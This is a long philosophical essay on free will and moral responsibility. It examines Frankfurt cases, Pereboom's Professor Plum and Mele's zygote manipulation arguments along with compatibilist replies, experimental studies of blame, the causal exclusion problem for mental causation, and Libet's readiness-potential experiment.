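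Unlike Black, who only stands by, the past under determinism produces the act as well as ruling out the alternatives. Frankfurt saw this, and noted that incompatibilists could welcome the principle that people are not responsible if they acted because they could not have done otherwise. He proposed instead that people are not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise, and not because they really wanted to. Ana really wanted the money, so this principle does not excuse her. But a hard determinist has no reason to accept the word "only" when the past also settled what Ana wanted. In a 1982 paper, also called *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer made the related point that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt about his examples.

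### Flickers and a dilemma

Some philosophers who think responsibility requires alternatives have looked for ones that Black leaves open. Ana could not have avoided deciding to keep the money, but she could have avoided deciding it on her own, since Black might have had to step in. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled Ana, and it is hard to see how the chance of being controlled could make her responsible for what she did by herself. Some defenders answer that the flicker matters as a sign that nothing determined her act.

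Another reply is a dilemma about how Black knows when to act. Frankfurt suggests that Black might watch for a twitch in Jones's face. If the twitch, or whatever causes it, guarantees Jones's decision, the decision is determined, and libertarians will not agree that Jones is responsible. If neither guarantees it, Jones could still have decided otherwise after the twitch.

Philosophers have designed new cases to avoid the dilemma. In one of Pereboom's cases, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. A device in his brain would make him choose to cheat if such a reason occurred to him, but none does, and he cheats without the device acting. Nothing determined his decision, yet he could not have decided to pay, because the moral reason he needed would have set off the device first. One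 may still feel that Joe is to blame because he could have thought harder about what he was doing, which would have been an alternative.

Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a case in which Black doesn't need a sign of what Jones will decide. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it himself at that moment. To rule out all other decisions, the process must also block the brain events that would have realised them, and critics suspect that this is the same as determining the outcome.

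The dilemma matters less for Ana, whose decision is assumed to be determined. Hard determinists already think she does not deserve blame, but not because of Black, who never interfered. If she is blameless, it is because of what actually produced her act. So Frankfurt's case gives even hard determinists some reason to stop basing their view on the mere lack of alternatives, and Pereboom bases his on the sources of action instead.

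There is still a direct argument that blame requires alternatives. If Ana is to blame for taking the notes, she ought to have left them, and if she ought to have left them, she could have. This argument does not apply to praise, since people who act well have done what they ought to do. When Martin Luther refused to recant and reportedly said "I can do no other", few people thought less of him for it. Those who think praise also requires alternatives can say that Luther had them earlier, when his choices were forming his character. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, accordingly requires only that the person was able to act otherwise on some occasion. If the Consequence Argument is sound, even this condition excuses everyone in a determined world, because no one there is ever able to act otherwise.

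### Only the actual causes

In a 2016 book, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio takes the lesson of Frankfurt's case further than he did, arguing that whether an act is free depends only on its actual causes. Fischer and Ravizza explained responding to reasons by asking what a person's deliberation would have led to if the reasons had been different. To explain it using only actual causes, Sartorio argues that absences can be causes. For example, a plant dies because nobody waters it, and Ana took the notes partly because nobody was watching.

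Nobody was watching Ben, the compulsive thief, either, but that had no influence on him. Ana and Ben therefore differ in what actually caused their thefts, as well as in what they would have done in front of a witness. With Black standing by, Ana would have taken the notes even in front of a witness, because he would have made her. But the empty bus stop still helped cause her theft, because she took it into account when deciding and Black did not intervene.

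Some philosophers doubt that absences cause anything. If the absence of a witness helped to cause the theft, it seems that the absence of a policeman did too, as did the absence of anyone else who would have deterred it. It is also hard to tell that the empty bus stop influenced Ana but not Ben without asking what each would have done if someone else had been there. Sartorio can reply that asking this is only how we find out what the causes were.

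If she is right, compatibilists can leave the Consequence Argument unanswered, and Ana's freedom depends entirely on what her reasons and her weighing of them caused that afternoon. If alternatives do matter, those same mental causes must also make it true that Ana could have left the money. Vihvelin thinks they do, because the dispositions Ana used in deciding to keep it are the ones that made her able to return it. On van Inwagen's view, no improvement in those dispositions would give her a choice. Even if Ana had been wiser and more sensitive to other people, and had returned the wallet with all the money in it, she would have had no more choice about that than about the theft.

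## Cases in which someone else plants the mental causes

Black never interfered with Ana, so her own reasons still explain what she did. In other thought experiments, someone does interfere, by giving a person the mental causes that compatibilists count as freedom. In *Metaphysics* (1963), Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who has wired a man to an instrument and can make him will different things by pressing its buttons. The physiologist presses one button, and the man wills to raise his hand and raises it. Then the physiologist puts a rifle in the man's hands, aims it at a passer-by and presses the button that makes the man will to pull the trigger. Nothing obstructs the man, and his body does what he wills, but Taylor concluded that he is a puppet, neither free nor responsible.

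De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, list this among the earliest cases of its kind. It is a good counterexample to the view that people are free whenever nothing stops them from doing what they will. But later compatibilists can agree with Taylor, because the man with the rifle fails their tests too. He doesn't deliberate, and he would have fired whatever reasons he had not to. To challenge these compatibilists, a critic needs a case in which the victim passes all their tests and differs from an ordinary person only in how he came to pass them.

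### Professor Plum

Pereboom has been refining a case like this since 1995. In the version from his 2014 book, which Gregg Caruso summarises in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Professor Plum decides to murder White for personal gain, and succeeds. Pereboom tells the story four times. Plum's reasoning is the same each time, down to the brain states involved, and each time he meets the conditions of several compatibilists:

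- Hume: Plum acts in character, because selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him, and his desire to kill is not irresistible.
- Frankfurt: Plum wants this desire to be the one that moves him.
- Fischer and Ravizza: Plum's deliberation responds to reasons. If he had expected worse consequences for himself, he would not have decided to kill White.
- Jay Wallace, who looks for a general ability to govern oneself by moral reasons: Plum has this ability, and usually acts morally when his selfish reasons are weak.

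Only the origin of the reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. Without the button he would not have done so.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life. They made him often, though not always, selfish, intending that in these exact circumstances he would decide to kill White.
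3. Plum's community trained him to reason selfishly, and finished the training before he was able to resist or change it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature made him as selfish as he is and settled that he would kill White.

Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He thinks it would be unprincipled to say that Plum becomes responsible in Case 2 just because the scientists did their work decades earlier. In Case 3 a community replaces the scientists, but Plum has no more control over his training than he had over the programming. In Case 4 nobody sets out to make him selfish, but Pereboom argues that this does not matter either, because Plum would still not be responsible in Case 1 if a machine that came into existence by chance had altered his brain. He concludes that the best explanation for all four cases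 is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. Ana is in the same position as Plum in Case 4, though her crime is smaller.

Case 3 resembles the story of JoJo, the dictator's son, whom Wolf excuses because he could not see what was wrong with his values. That reason does not fit Plum well, because Plum can understand moral reasons and often acts on them.

A compatibilist may suspect that small differences between neighbouring cases add up, so that Plum becomes a little more responsible at each step. Pereboom can answer that the same explanation of why Plum is not responsible is available in all four cases. But other explanations are possible, because somebody uses Plum to get White killed in Cases 1 and 2 and nobody does in Case 3, which is not a small difference.

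Matheson (2016) explains that Pereboom's argument is both a counterexample and a generalisation. If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, then mental causes that work exactly as these compatibilists require are not sufficient for responsibility. A compatibilist could accept this and add a condition about where the mental causes came from. But if the generalisation also works, no added condition will help unless it rules out determinism. Either way, Plum's reasoning makes a difference, because it leads to White's death in every case.

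### Diana and Ernie

Some critics doubt that a man is still reasoning for himself when scientists are pressing buttons in his brain. Alfred Mele's zygote argument avoids this worry. (A zygote is a fertilised egg.) Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the story. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into someone who will bring the event about, and she makes that zygote. Thirty years later Ernie is a sane, self-controlled man who reasons well and whom nobody has coerced. He judges that a certain act is best and does it, and the event follows. Mele's argument runs:

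1. Ernie is not free, or morally responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came into being in a deterministic universe.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility distinguishes the origin of Ernie's zygote from the origin of a normal human zygote in such a universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

To support the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary in the ordinary way. The man it grows into does everything that Ernie does, down to the smallest detail. Neither man had any say about what caused his zygote, about the rest of the universe at the time or about the laws of nature. Mele asks how it could matter to their freedom that a goddess made one zygote and blind forces made the other. (Mele is not a hard determinist, but this argument keeps him from endorsing compatibilism.)

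Diana finishes her work before Ernie exists, so she never overrides or damages an existing mind. Ernie can also have whatever history compatibilists require, including a childhood in which he learned to see his choices as his own doing. Mele's argument moves from Ernie to everyone else in one step, so small differences cannot add up.

Kearns objects to the "because" in the first premise. If Ernie is unfree only because he is determined, the premise assumes what Mele set out to show. If he is unfree because he is both determined and designed, the second premise is false, since ordinary determined people were not designed. The remaining possibility is that the design alone makes him unfree. To test this, Kearns imagines that the universe is not deterministic and that every few seconds Ernie has a small chance of collapsing, though he never does. Diana's design may still seem to make him unfree.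 If it does, determinism is not what makes him unfree, but Mele's defence of the second premise depended on Ernie and ordinary people both being determined.

An incompatibilist could claim only that Ernie is not free, without saying why, and look for the explanation afterwards. This is roughly Pereboom's method. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he says that he uses manipulation to draw out a judgment that determinism alone does not prompt in many people, and then argues that the judgment survives when he removes the manipulation.

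Mele altered Pereboom's stories so that Plum's actions were not quite determined. Plum still seemed unfree, which suggests that determinism is not the best explanation of why he seems unfree. Pereboom can reply that a small chance of collapsing instead of acting gives Plum no more control than he had before. That reply suits a hard incompatibilist, but not a hard determinist, who needs determinism itself to be the reason Plum is unfree.

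### The hard-line reply

Some compatibilists deny that the victims in these stories are blameless, which Michael McKenna calls taking a hard line. Frankfurt took one of the hardest lines, holding that how freely people act does not depend on the origin of the conditions that lead to their choices. On this view, Plum is equally responsible in all four cases because the same things happen in his head.

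Another of Mele's stories, which De Marco and Cyr quote, shows the problem with this view. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon. Frankfurt would have to say that she acted as freely as Chuck does.

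McKenna has suggested a milder version, on which Sally is just as responsible as Chuck for killing someone but is responsible for fewer things overall. Chuck is also to blame for his character, because when he was young he enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations about it, which he freely set out to get rid of. Other compatibilists say that manipulation reduces the victim's blame without removing it. Patrick Todd argues against them that if Diana's plan reduces Ernie's blame, and determined people are no different from Ernie, then determinism reduces everyone's blame, which he thinks compatibilists cannot accept. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that they can, because people who deserve less blame may still deserve some.

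McKenna's best-known reply takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He starts from Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe, and says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to think him blameless. If no step between the cases makes a difference, as Pereboom insists, then it is also unclear whether Plum is blameless in Case 1. McKenna adds that some new parents and religious converts report sudden changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled. He thinks our judgments about responsibility developed alongside everyday practices, and that we should not expect them to settle cases in which someone is controlled by radio.

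Pereboom answers that someone can be undecided about Case 4 in two ways. They might think no further argument could settle the question, and so remain undecided about Case 1 too. Or they might still be inquiring, and considering Case 1 could change their mind. He thinks only the second attitude is reasonable at the start.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism gives a similar reversal of the zygote argument. Ernie's naturally conceived double, whom the entry calls Bert, satisfies all the conditions by which we ordinarily judge people free. If Diana's role makes no difference, we could just as well infer that Ernie is free too. The entry cites Fischer, who replied to Mele in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, as developing this criticism.

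If there is no relevant difference between manipulated agents and ordinary determined ones, we can therefore conclude either that both are responsible or that neither is, depending on which initial judgment is firmer. Pereboom has some advantage here, because people disagree from the outset about whether ordinary determined agents are responsible, while many of them readily excuse Plum in Case 1. But he admits that his argument is not "rationally coercive" and that compatibilists who do not share his intuitions are not being irrational.

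### The soft-line reply

Other compatibilists agree that at least some of these victims are blameless and look for what sets them apart from Ana. Fischer, for instance, excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2. He and Ravizza require that the mechanism behind an action be the person's own, and he argues that a selfish impulse the neuroscientists trigger by pressing a button fails this condition.

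In reply, Pereboom makes the interference smaller. Bad news, such as a team's defeat, often makes people behave badly, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly, yet we do not say that their reasoning has stopped being their own. Suppose the neuroscientists induce 15 units of selfishness in Plum, just enough to make him decide to kill White. If he had just had a pay rise, he would have needed 16 units to reach that decision, and he would have spared her. So his reasoning still responds to circumstances, and seems to be as much his own as that of someone who has just had bad news.

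This answers Fischer effectively, but the more the button's effect resembles a bad mood, the more willing people may be to blame Plum. Pereboom foresees that some readers will waver and reminds them that the scientists had calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder.

Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum does not act intentionally at all in Case 1, because the causal chain is deviant. The chain is deviant in the case of Davidson's climber because nerves make him lose his grip, and in Plum's case because it runs through other people's agency. Ordinary determinism does not make a chain deviant, so Ana still took the money intentionally. Buckareff's explanation works best where someone directly controls the agent, which Diana never does.

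De Marco and Cyr divide soft-line replies into two main types. Some compatibilists excuse victims because of their relation to a manipulator. Others excuse them because something bypassed their capacities, such as the capacity to assess and endorse their own values, as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains. (This is a narrower use of "bypass" than the one in which a person's mental states play no part at all. Sally's new values do move her, but she had no chance to accept or reject them.)

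The first type cannot account for the case of Natalie, a woman as kind as Sally, whose values change in the same way because of a freak electromagnetic storm over her house. The second type cannot account for the case of Ernie.

| Person | Did someone plan what they would do? | Did something override capacities they already had? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | No | Yes |
| Ernie | Yes | No |
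| Ana | No | No |

Compatibilists who count only a planner as an excuse have to blame Natalie for what a storm did to her, and those who count only overriding have to hold Ernie responsible. Compatibilists can excuse all three people and still blame Ana if they accept both excuses. Critics may say that this merely lists the verdicts that compatibilists want. But threats and hallucinations are also quite different excuses, and nobody thinks that we must choose between them.

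### Reacting to the controller

Vihvelin suggests that Ernie and Plum seem unfree because we see them as somebody's tools. She then offers a dilemma, which De Marco and Cyr summarise. If being a tool is a good reason to excuse people, it does not excuse ordinary determined people, since nobody is using them. If it is a bad reason, our reaction to Ernie and Plum is not evidence of anything.

Pereboom's undesigned machine and Natalie's storm are meant to answer this, because neither involves a controller. But in both cases something interferes with an adult's mind. To show that determinism is what troubles us, a story would need to have no controller and no interference, and Ana's story already has neither. Incompatibilists think she is unfree, but they cannot use this verdict as evidence against compatibilists, who dispute it.

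Being manipulated by someone else does not always excuse a person. The Stanford entry points out that people who give in to a clever sales pitch often blame themselves afterwards because they think they could have resisted.

Nahmias has proposed a more exact account of what controllers add. If Plum had been kinder, we would expect the neuroscientists to turn up his selfishness until he killed White anyway. Case 4 has no neuroscientists to compensate, so a kinder Plum might have spared her. Pereboom responds by stipulating that the equipment cannot produce more than 15 units. That removes the difference from the story, though readers may still imagine that the neuroscientists would have found another way to make Plum kill her.

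### Experiments on manipulated killers

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested which features of manipulation people respond to. They ran seven online experiments in the United States, each with 480 participants, using six stories about chains of events that end in a death.

In one story Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan. A tourist who wants to kill him drops a pill from a skyscraper into the coffee of a businessman at the same table. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table over on purpose, and Cedric falls backwards and dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee. It splashes the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, and he jumps up meaning to kill Cedric. Participants rated statements about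 each of them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first experiment gave these averages across all six stories for the person in the businessman's role:

| Statement | Manipulated by a person | Set off by an animal or object |
|---|---|---|
| He caused the death | 4.52 | 6.03 |
| He exercised free will | 2.64 | 5.62 |
| He is morally responsible | 3.55 | 5.74 |
| He deserves blame | 3.38 | 5.55 |

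Participants tended to agree that the manipulated killer caused the death, but not that he exercised free will. So people do not automatically treat a desire that leads to action as free.

The later experiments added features of manipulation one at a time. Ratings of the businessman did not change significantly when the first cause was a person rather than an animal or object, when that person acted intentionally, or when he foresaw what the businessman would do. Other features lowered the ratings. On a combined score for all four statements, a businessman who meant to kill Cedric averaged 5.83 when the tourist merely foresaw that the businessman would jump up, and 5.47 when the tourist wanted him to. In the next experiment, the score was 5.44 when the tourist wanted only to fluster the businessman and 4.87 when the tourist also wanted Cedric dead.

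The largest drop came in the last experiment, in which the tourist always wanted Cedric dead. The businessman scored 5.42 when the tourist used a falling nut to provoke him and 3.63 when the tourist used the drug. The smaller effects are somewhat uncertain, because the businessman had scored 0.55 lower (4.87) in the same nut scenario in the previous experiment, with different participants. The drug's effect, a drop of 1.79, is more than three times as large as that difference.

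Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people care how firmly an outcome depends on someone's mind. Romeo will find a way round a wall to reach Juliet, but iron filings will not find a way round a card to reach a magnet. A manipulator who intends a death would likewise bring it about in many different circumstances, so the death depends less on what the manipulated person thinks. This fits Nahmias's point about the neuroscientists.

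They conclude that the two premises of a manipulation argument cannot both be true, at least if ordinary judgments decide whether the victim is responsible. People judged the victim not responsible only when the manipulator bypassed the victim's normal reasoning, and determinism does not do that. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, agree that people's beliefs and desires still cause their actions if determinism is true.

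But the drug is much cruder than the methods in the philosophers' best cases. Plum deliberates in Case 1, and Ernie has reasoned normally all his life. Also, nothing in the pigeon story settles in advance what the businessman will do, so participants who blamed him may have assumed he could have stayed in his seat.

A 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo describe, used Pereboom's own four cases. People gave significantly different ratings of freedom, responsibility and blame in all four, and the average fell below the midpoint only when someone directly and deliberately manipulated the killer. People excused him much less when a brain tumour had the same effect as the manipulator. This supports Vihvelin, since the man has no more control over a tumour than over a neuroscientist's manipulation. Pereboom can reply that people are being inconsistent, and that he offers the argument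 to correct them.

Chandra Sripada found in 2012 that manipulation seemed to lower ratings because people thought that the act did not reflect who the victim really was, or that the manipulator had distorted the information he acted on. Neither is true of Ernie, since his act expresses the only character he has ever had and Diana has told him no lies. If Sripada is right about why the ratings fall, we would expect many people to hold Ernie responsible, and Mele's first premise would lose much of its appeal.

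## Whether the brain leaves the mind any causal work

The manipulators in these stories all assume that once Plum or Ernie has the reasons, those reasons will move his body. Compatibilists make the same assumption, since they think freedom consists in having the right mental causes. But Ana's hand closed because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because nerve cells fired, and those cells fired because of the electrical and chemical state of other cells. If this account is complete, it is hard to see what her decision contributed.

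List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, quote the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who denies that he consciously chose coffee over tea. Events in his brain made the choice, he writes, and he merely witnessed it. They think remarks like this rest on an argument from the philosophy of mind, which they present and try to refute.

### The exclusion argument

The argument adapts one by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim:

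1. An action is free only if the person's mental states cause it.
2. If an effect has a cause at a certain time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
3. Mental states depend on underlying physical states, which guarantee them, but they are not identical to any physical states.
4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, it has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination.
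5. So there are no free actions.

Overdetermination occurs when two independent causes are each enough to produce the effect, as when two assassins shoot the same target at the same moment. Ana's decision and her brain state are not independent, because the brain state guarantees the decision.

Suppose that Ana freely took the notes. Her decision must have caused her to take them. But when she made the decision, a physical state, mostly in her brain, was also sufficient for her hand to close. The decision depended on this state but was not identical to it. By the fourth premise, the exclusion principle, the physical state was therefore the only cause, and the decision was not a cause. So she did not take the notes freely, and the same reasoning applies to every other action.

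This would be a case of bypassing, and it would threaten compatibilism more seriously than determinism does, because it would remove the causes that compatibilists think freedom consists in. It would also be a problem for d'Holbach's hard determinism, because he thought that motives compel the will.

The premises are not about the distant past and do not imply that only one future is possible. List and Menzies show that a similar argument works if causes only make their effects highly probable. Libertarians who think that mental states cause free actions therefore must answer it too. Conversely, the second premise would be false in a deterministic world where nonphysical minds moved bodies that physical causes alone would not have moved.

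Giving up that premise would not be enough, because List and Menzies have another version of the argument that instead assumes causes are sufficient for their effects. If Ana's decision was sufficient for the theft, and her brain state guaranteed the decision, then her brain state was sufficient for the theft too. The exclusion principle then rules out the decision as a cause, as before.

### Causes that make a difference

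List and Menzies reject the exclusion principle. They distinguish two ideas of causation. On one, a cause produces its effect through some force or power, as a billiard ball does when it strikes another. On the other, a cause makes a difference to its effect, which requires two statements to be true:

- The positive conditional: if the cause were to occur, the effect would occur.
- The negative conditional: if the cause were not to occur, the effect would not occur.

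They illustrate this with a flask that breaks because the water in it is boiling. The exact positions and motions of all the molecules were sufficient for the break. But if the molecules had been moving slightly differently, the water would still have been boiling and the flask would still have broken. The exact positions and motions therefore fail the negative conditional, while the boiling satisfies both conditionals. So an effect can have both a sufficient physical condition and a distinct difference-making cause, contrary to the exclusion principle.

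We can apply the same tests to Ana.

| Candidate cause | If it occurred, would the effect occur? | If it did not occur, would the effect be absent? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact arrangement of the molecules | Yes | No, a slightly different arrangement would also break the flask |
| The boiling of the water | Yes | Yes |
| The exact state of Ana's brain | Yes | No, a slightly different state could realise the same decision |
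| Ana's decision to keep the notes | Yes | Yes |

The result depends on whether the effect would still occur if the cause had a slightly different physical basis. List and Menzies call this condition realization-insensitivity. They show that when a mental state passes both tests and meets this condition, it is a difference-making cause and its exact physical basis is not, so the mental cause excludes the physical one.

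Whether an ordinary decision meets the condition is an empirical question. If Ana's hand would have stayed still had even one nerve cell fired slightly later, her exact brain state would also be a difference-maker. That seems unlikely, because intentions that failed with any variation in nerve cell activity would rarely lead to action.

The reply is hard to reconcile with List's own account of the ability to do otherwise. On that account, a slight physical difference could have led Ana to return the money, even with the same desires and the same weighing. In that case, her decision may pass both tests, but her desires fail the positive conditional.

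The negative conditional also gives the wrong result in the case where a spasm would otherwise have closed Ana's fingers. List and Menzies set this kind of case aside, saying that such cases need a more sophisticated analysis.

### Production, identity and autonomy

Kim defended the exclusion principle by insisting that causes produce their effects. Signals from Ana's brain travelled down her nerves, and her decision added no further force. List and Menzies answer that scientists find causes through controlled experiments, which show what depends on what, without needing to detect an extra force.

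The production view also casts doubt on causes other than mental ones. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, argues that if the exclusion problem arises for mental causes, it arises for the causes in every science except the most basic one. Particles would then produce the effects we attribute to nerve cells, and neither Harris nor his brain would have caused him to choose coffee.

Responsibility does not seem to require production either. A parent who lets a baby starve transmits no force to the baby, yet we blame the parent because feeding the baby would have saved it.

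Kim's solution was to deny the third premise and say that mental states are physical states. Ana's decision was then an event in her brain, so the two cannot compete as causes. List and Menzies object that different brain states can realise the same mental state. They add that people can rationally control their intentions but not their brain states, which they are seldom aware of. Moore reports in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* that Kim himself worried that this solution looked like "a form of mental irrealism".

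The view that mental states are brain states may still be enough for a compatibilist. The first premise requires that mental states cause free actions, but List and Menzies acknowledge that it does not require those states to be distinct from brain states. If Ana's decision was a brain event, the decision still caused her hand to move.

Other philosophers concede that mental states have no physical effects but hold that they cause other mental states. Moore calls this the autonomy solution and illustrates it with Marvin, who is crying because his gecko died. A physical process made his tear glands work, but his belief about the gecko made him sad. Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu reached the same conclusion using tests much like List and Menzies's. Marvin would be sad if he had the belief and would not be if he lacked it. But the belief does not determine which exact brain state underlies his sadness,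 because several different ones could.

This means that Ana's decision did not cause the precise path of each molecule in her fingers. In the 2014 paper that Moore discusses, Zhong allowed that mental states can also cause behaviour described at a higher level than physics, so the decision could still have caused her to take the money. A compatibilist loses little by accepting that the decision did not cause the molecules' paths, since nobody blames Ana for those.

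Moore objects that the autonomy solution has its own exclusion problem, which Kim called Edwards's Dictum. The theologian Jonathan Edwards held that God re-creates the universe at every moment, so nothing now depends on what existed a moment ago. Moore compares this to a cartoon, where the lines in one frame are enough to show Bugs Bunny eating a carrot, whatever the earlier frames showed. Likewise, Marvin's present brain state is enough for his sadness, so his earlier belief seems to play no part in causing it. Moore thinks this defeats Zhong's and Pernu's models as they stand, though he then uses principles about action to defend mental causation.

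I do not think the cartoon shows that much. The lines are enough to make the picture, but somebody drew them to continue the earlier frames. Unless Edwards was right about God, we can still ask why Marvin has this brain state now, and his belief about the gecko may be part of the answer.

### The pocket calculator

Weslake examines a more developed version of the difference-making view, James Woodward's interventionism. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by any other route. (Weslake calls the view that mental and physical causes can coexist "compatibilism", but this has nothing to do with free will.)

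Michael Baumgartner objects that we can never properly test whether a mental state matters in addition to the brain state. In Ana's case, we would have to change her decision while keeping her brain state fixed, which is impossible if the brain state guarantees the decision. Weslake replies that a good experiment needs to control only for factors that could vary independently of the one it tests. He concludes that interventionists are entitled to reject the exclusion principle.

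However, his defence leaves a problem about what thoughts mean. On many theories, what a belief is about depends partly on the person's surroundings. If someone else had owned the wallet, Ana's thought "the owner can spare it" would have been about that person, but her brain could have been in exactly the same state and her hand would have closed in the same way. But if we keep her surroundings fixed and change her belief by changing her brain, she may act differently. For interventionists, one successful test of this kind is enough to make the belief a cause.

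A pocket calculator passes the same test. The meaning of its internal states depends on their physical properties and on how people interpret them. If we keep the interpretation fixed and change the meaning by changing the physical state, the output may change. Yet the meaning does not cause the output. Weslake takes the example from Michael Rescorla and concludes that interventionists still need to explain how minds differ from calculators. They cannot reject every case with this structure, because air does cause a struck match to light, although only the oxygen in it matters.

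Compatibilists need this explanation more than most, since they want Ana to respond to reasons, and a reason is something that a thought is about. They could start by pointing out that Ana's thoughts about money get their meaning largely from her own dealings with it, whereas a calculator's numbers get theirs from its users. She can also discover that a belief is wrong and act differently as a result. This is promising, but it does not supply the general rules Weslake asks for about which causal models we may use.

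### Hard determinism and eliminating the mind

A brick that breaks a window may be both heavy and red, but it breaks the window because it is heavy. Similarly, an event in Ana's brain might be a decision and might move her hand, but not because it is a decision. Philosophers call this the problem of mental "quausation", from the Latin *qua*, meaning "as". In *Free Will and Mental Quausation*, Bernstein and Wilson (2016) argue that the problem of free will is another case of it, because we can ask whether a choice has effects as a free choice.

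They draw a parallel between the positions in the two debates:

| | Mind and body | Free will and determinism |
|---|---|---|
| What seems to leave no room | Physical causes | Determining causes |
| Deny the disputed thing | Eliminativist physicalism, on which there are no mental states such as beliefs | Hard determinism, on which there are no free choices |
| Keep both | Non-reductive physicalism, on which mental states depend on physical ones without being identical to them | Soft determinism, on which some determined choices are free |

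Bernstein and Wilson use the parallel to build a new argument against hard determinism and to identify a strategy that different soft determinist accounts share. One argument the parallel suggests is that sufficient physical causes are a poor reason to deny that we have beliefs, since beliefs can depend on physical states and still have effects. If hard determinists similarly infer from sufficient earlier causes that we have no free choice, their reasoning is equally poor.

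Hard determinists can accept every mental cause in Ana's story. They deny only that she has the freedom needed for basic desert. This argument would be a good one against a hard determinist who thought that earlier causes prevent our choices from having effects, but hard determinism doesn't require that view. Beliefs help to explain what people do, which gives us good reason to think they exist. But we can explain why Ana's hand closed without supposing that she deserves blame.

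The two kinds of sufficient cause also differ in how they relate to her decision. Her brain state existed at the same time as the decision, so we can ask which of them moved her hand. Her upbringing came earlier and affected her hand through the decision, so there was no competition between the upbringing and the decision. The source argument does not depend on such competition, so List and Menzies's reply does not affect it. Their reply can let soft determinists keep mental causes, but soft determinists still have to show that those causes are enough for freedom.

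### Humbach's case against mental causes

Some critics of punishment deny that mental states have any effects. Humbach (2019), in *Neuroscience, Justice and the “Mental Causation” Fallacy*, argues that criminal law mistakenly assumes they do. A crime generally requires a voluntary act, and serious crimes usually also require a guilty state of mind. Humbach thinks these rules make sense only if mental states help cause what offenders do. He argues that the brain and nervous system produce every movement by ordinary physical processes, which leave no causal role for intentions. He adds that this would be true even if nerve cells fired partly by chance.

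Humbach argues that almost everyone believes in mental causes because intentions usually come before actions, and people fallaciously assume that whatever comes before an event must have caused it. If this belief is false, he argues, offenders may not deserve to suffer, and society should treat the coercion it still needs as a regrettable necessity.

Some legal writers have suggested that a guilty state of mind could justify punishment even if it had no effects. Humbach replies that a state of mind with no effects would be harmless, and that it is illogical to punish people for a harmless part of their personality. Compatibilists should agree with him, which is why they have to defend the claim that mental states have effects.

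Our evidence for mental causes goes beyond the order of events. D'Holbach's thirsty man doesn't drink when somebody tells him that the water is poisoned. We could tell half of a large group that their water was poisoned and see how many in each half drank. Humbach can correctly answer that the warning works by changing people's brains. But this rules out a mental cause only if we again assume the exclusion principle, that a physical cause leaves no room for a mental one.

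Humbach adopts Kim's view that causes produce their effects. He points out that on sunny days the hands of his watch move if and only if the sun crosses the sky, though neither causes the other. This is a good warning about correlations, but the watch fails the difference-making test because the sun would keep moving if he stopped the watch. He also thinks that lawyers mean production when they speak of "but-for" causes. But they usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did, which is a form of the negative conditional.

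Hard determinists may like Humbach's conclusion about punishment, but they cannot simply add his argument to d'Holbach's. Humbach excuses offenders because their motives had no effect on what they did, which contradicts d'Holbach's reason for excusing them, that their motives compelled them.

### Libet's clock

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the best-known experiment in this debate. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) describes the classic set-up, in which people watch a dot travel round a clock face and press a key whenever they want. Afterwards they report where the dot was when they decided to press.

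Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp record the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. In Libet's experiment it began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*. People using the clock usually report an intention about 200 milliseconds before they move, so the build-up began roughly half a second before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary actions unconsciously, though he thought people could still consciously veto them.

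List and Menzies also mention brain scans that Haynes and colleagues used to predict, 7 to 10 seconds in advance, which of two actions people would choose. Early signs of a choice should not in themselves trouble a compatibilist, since determinists expect decisions to have earlier causes. These signs would be a problem if they showed that the action would have happened even without the intention. If people can veto an action, that suggests it would not have happened without the intention.

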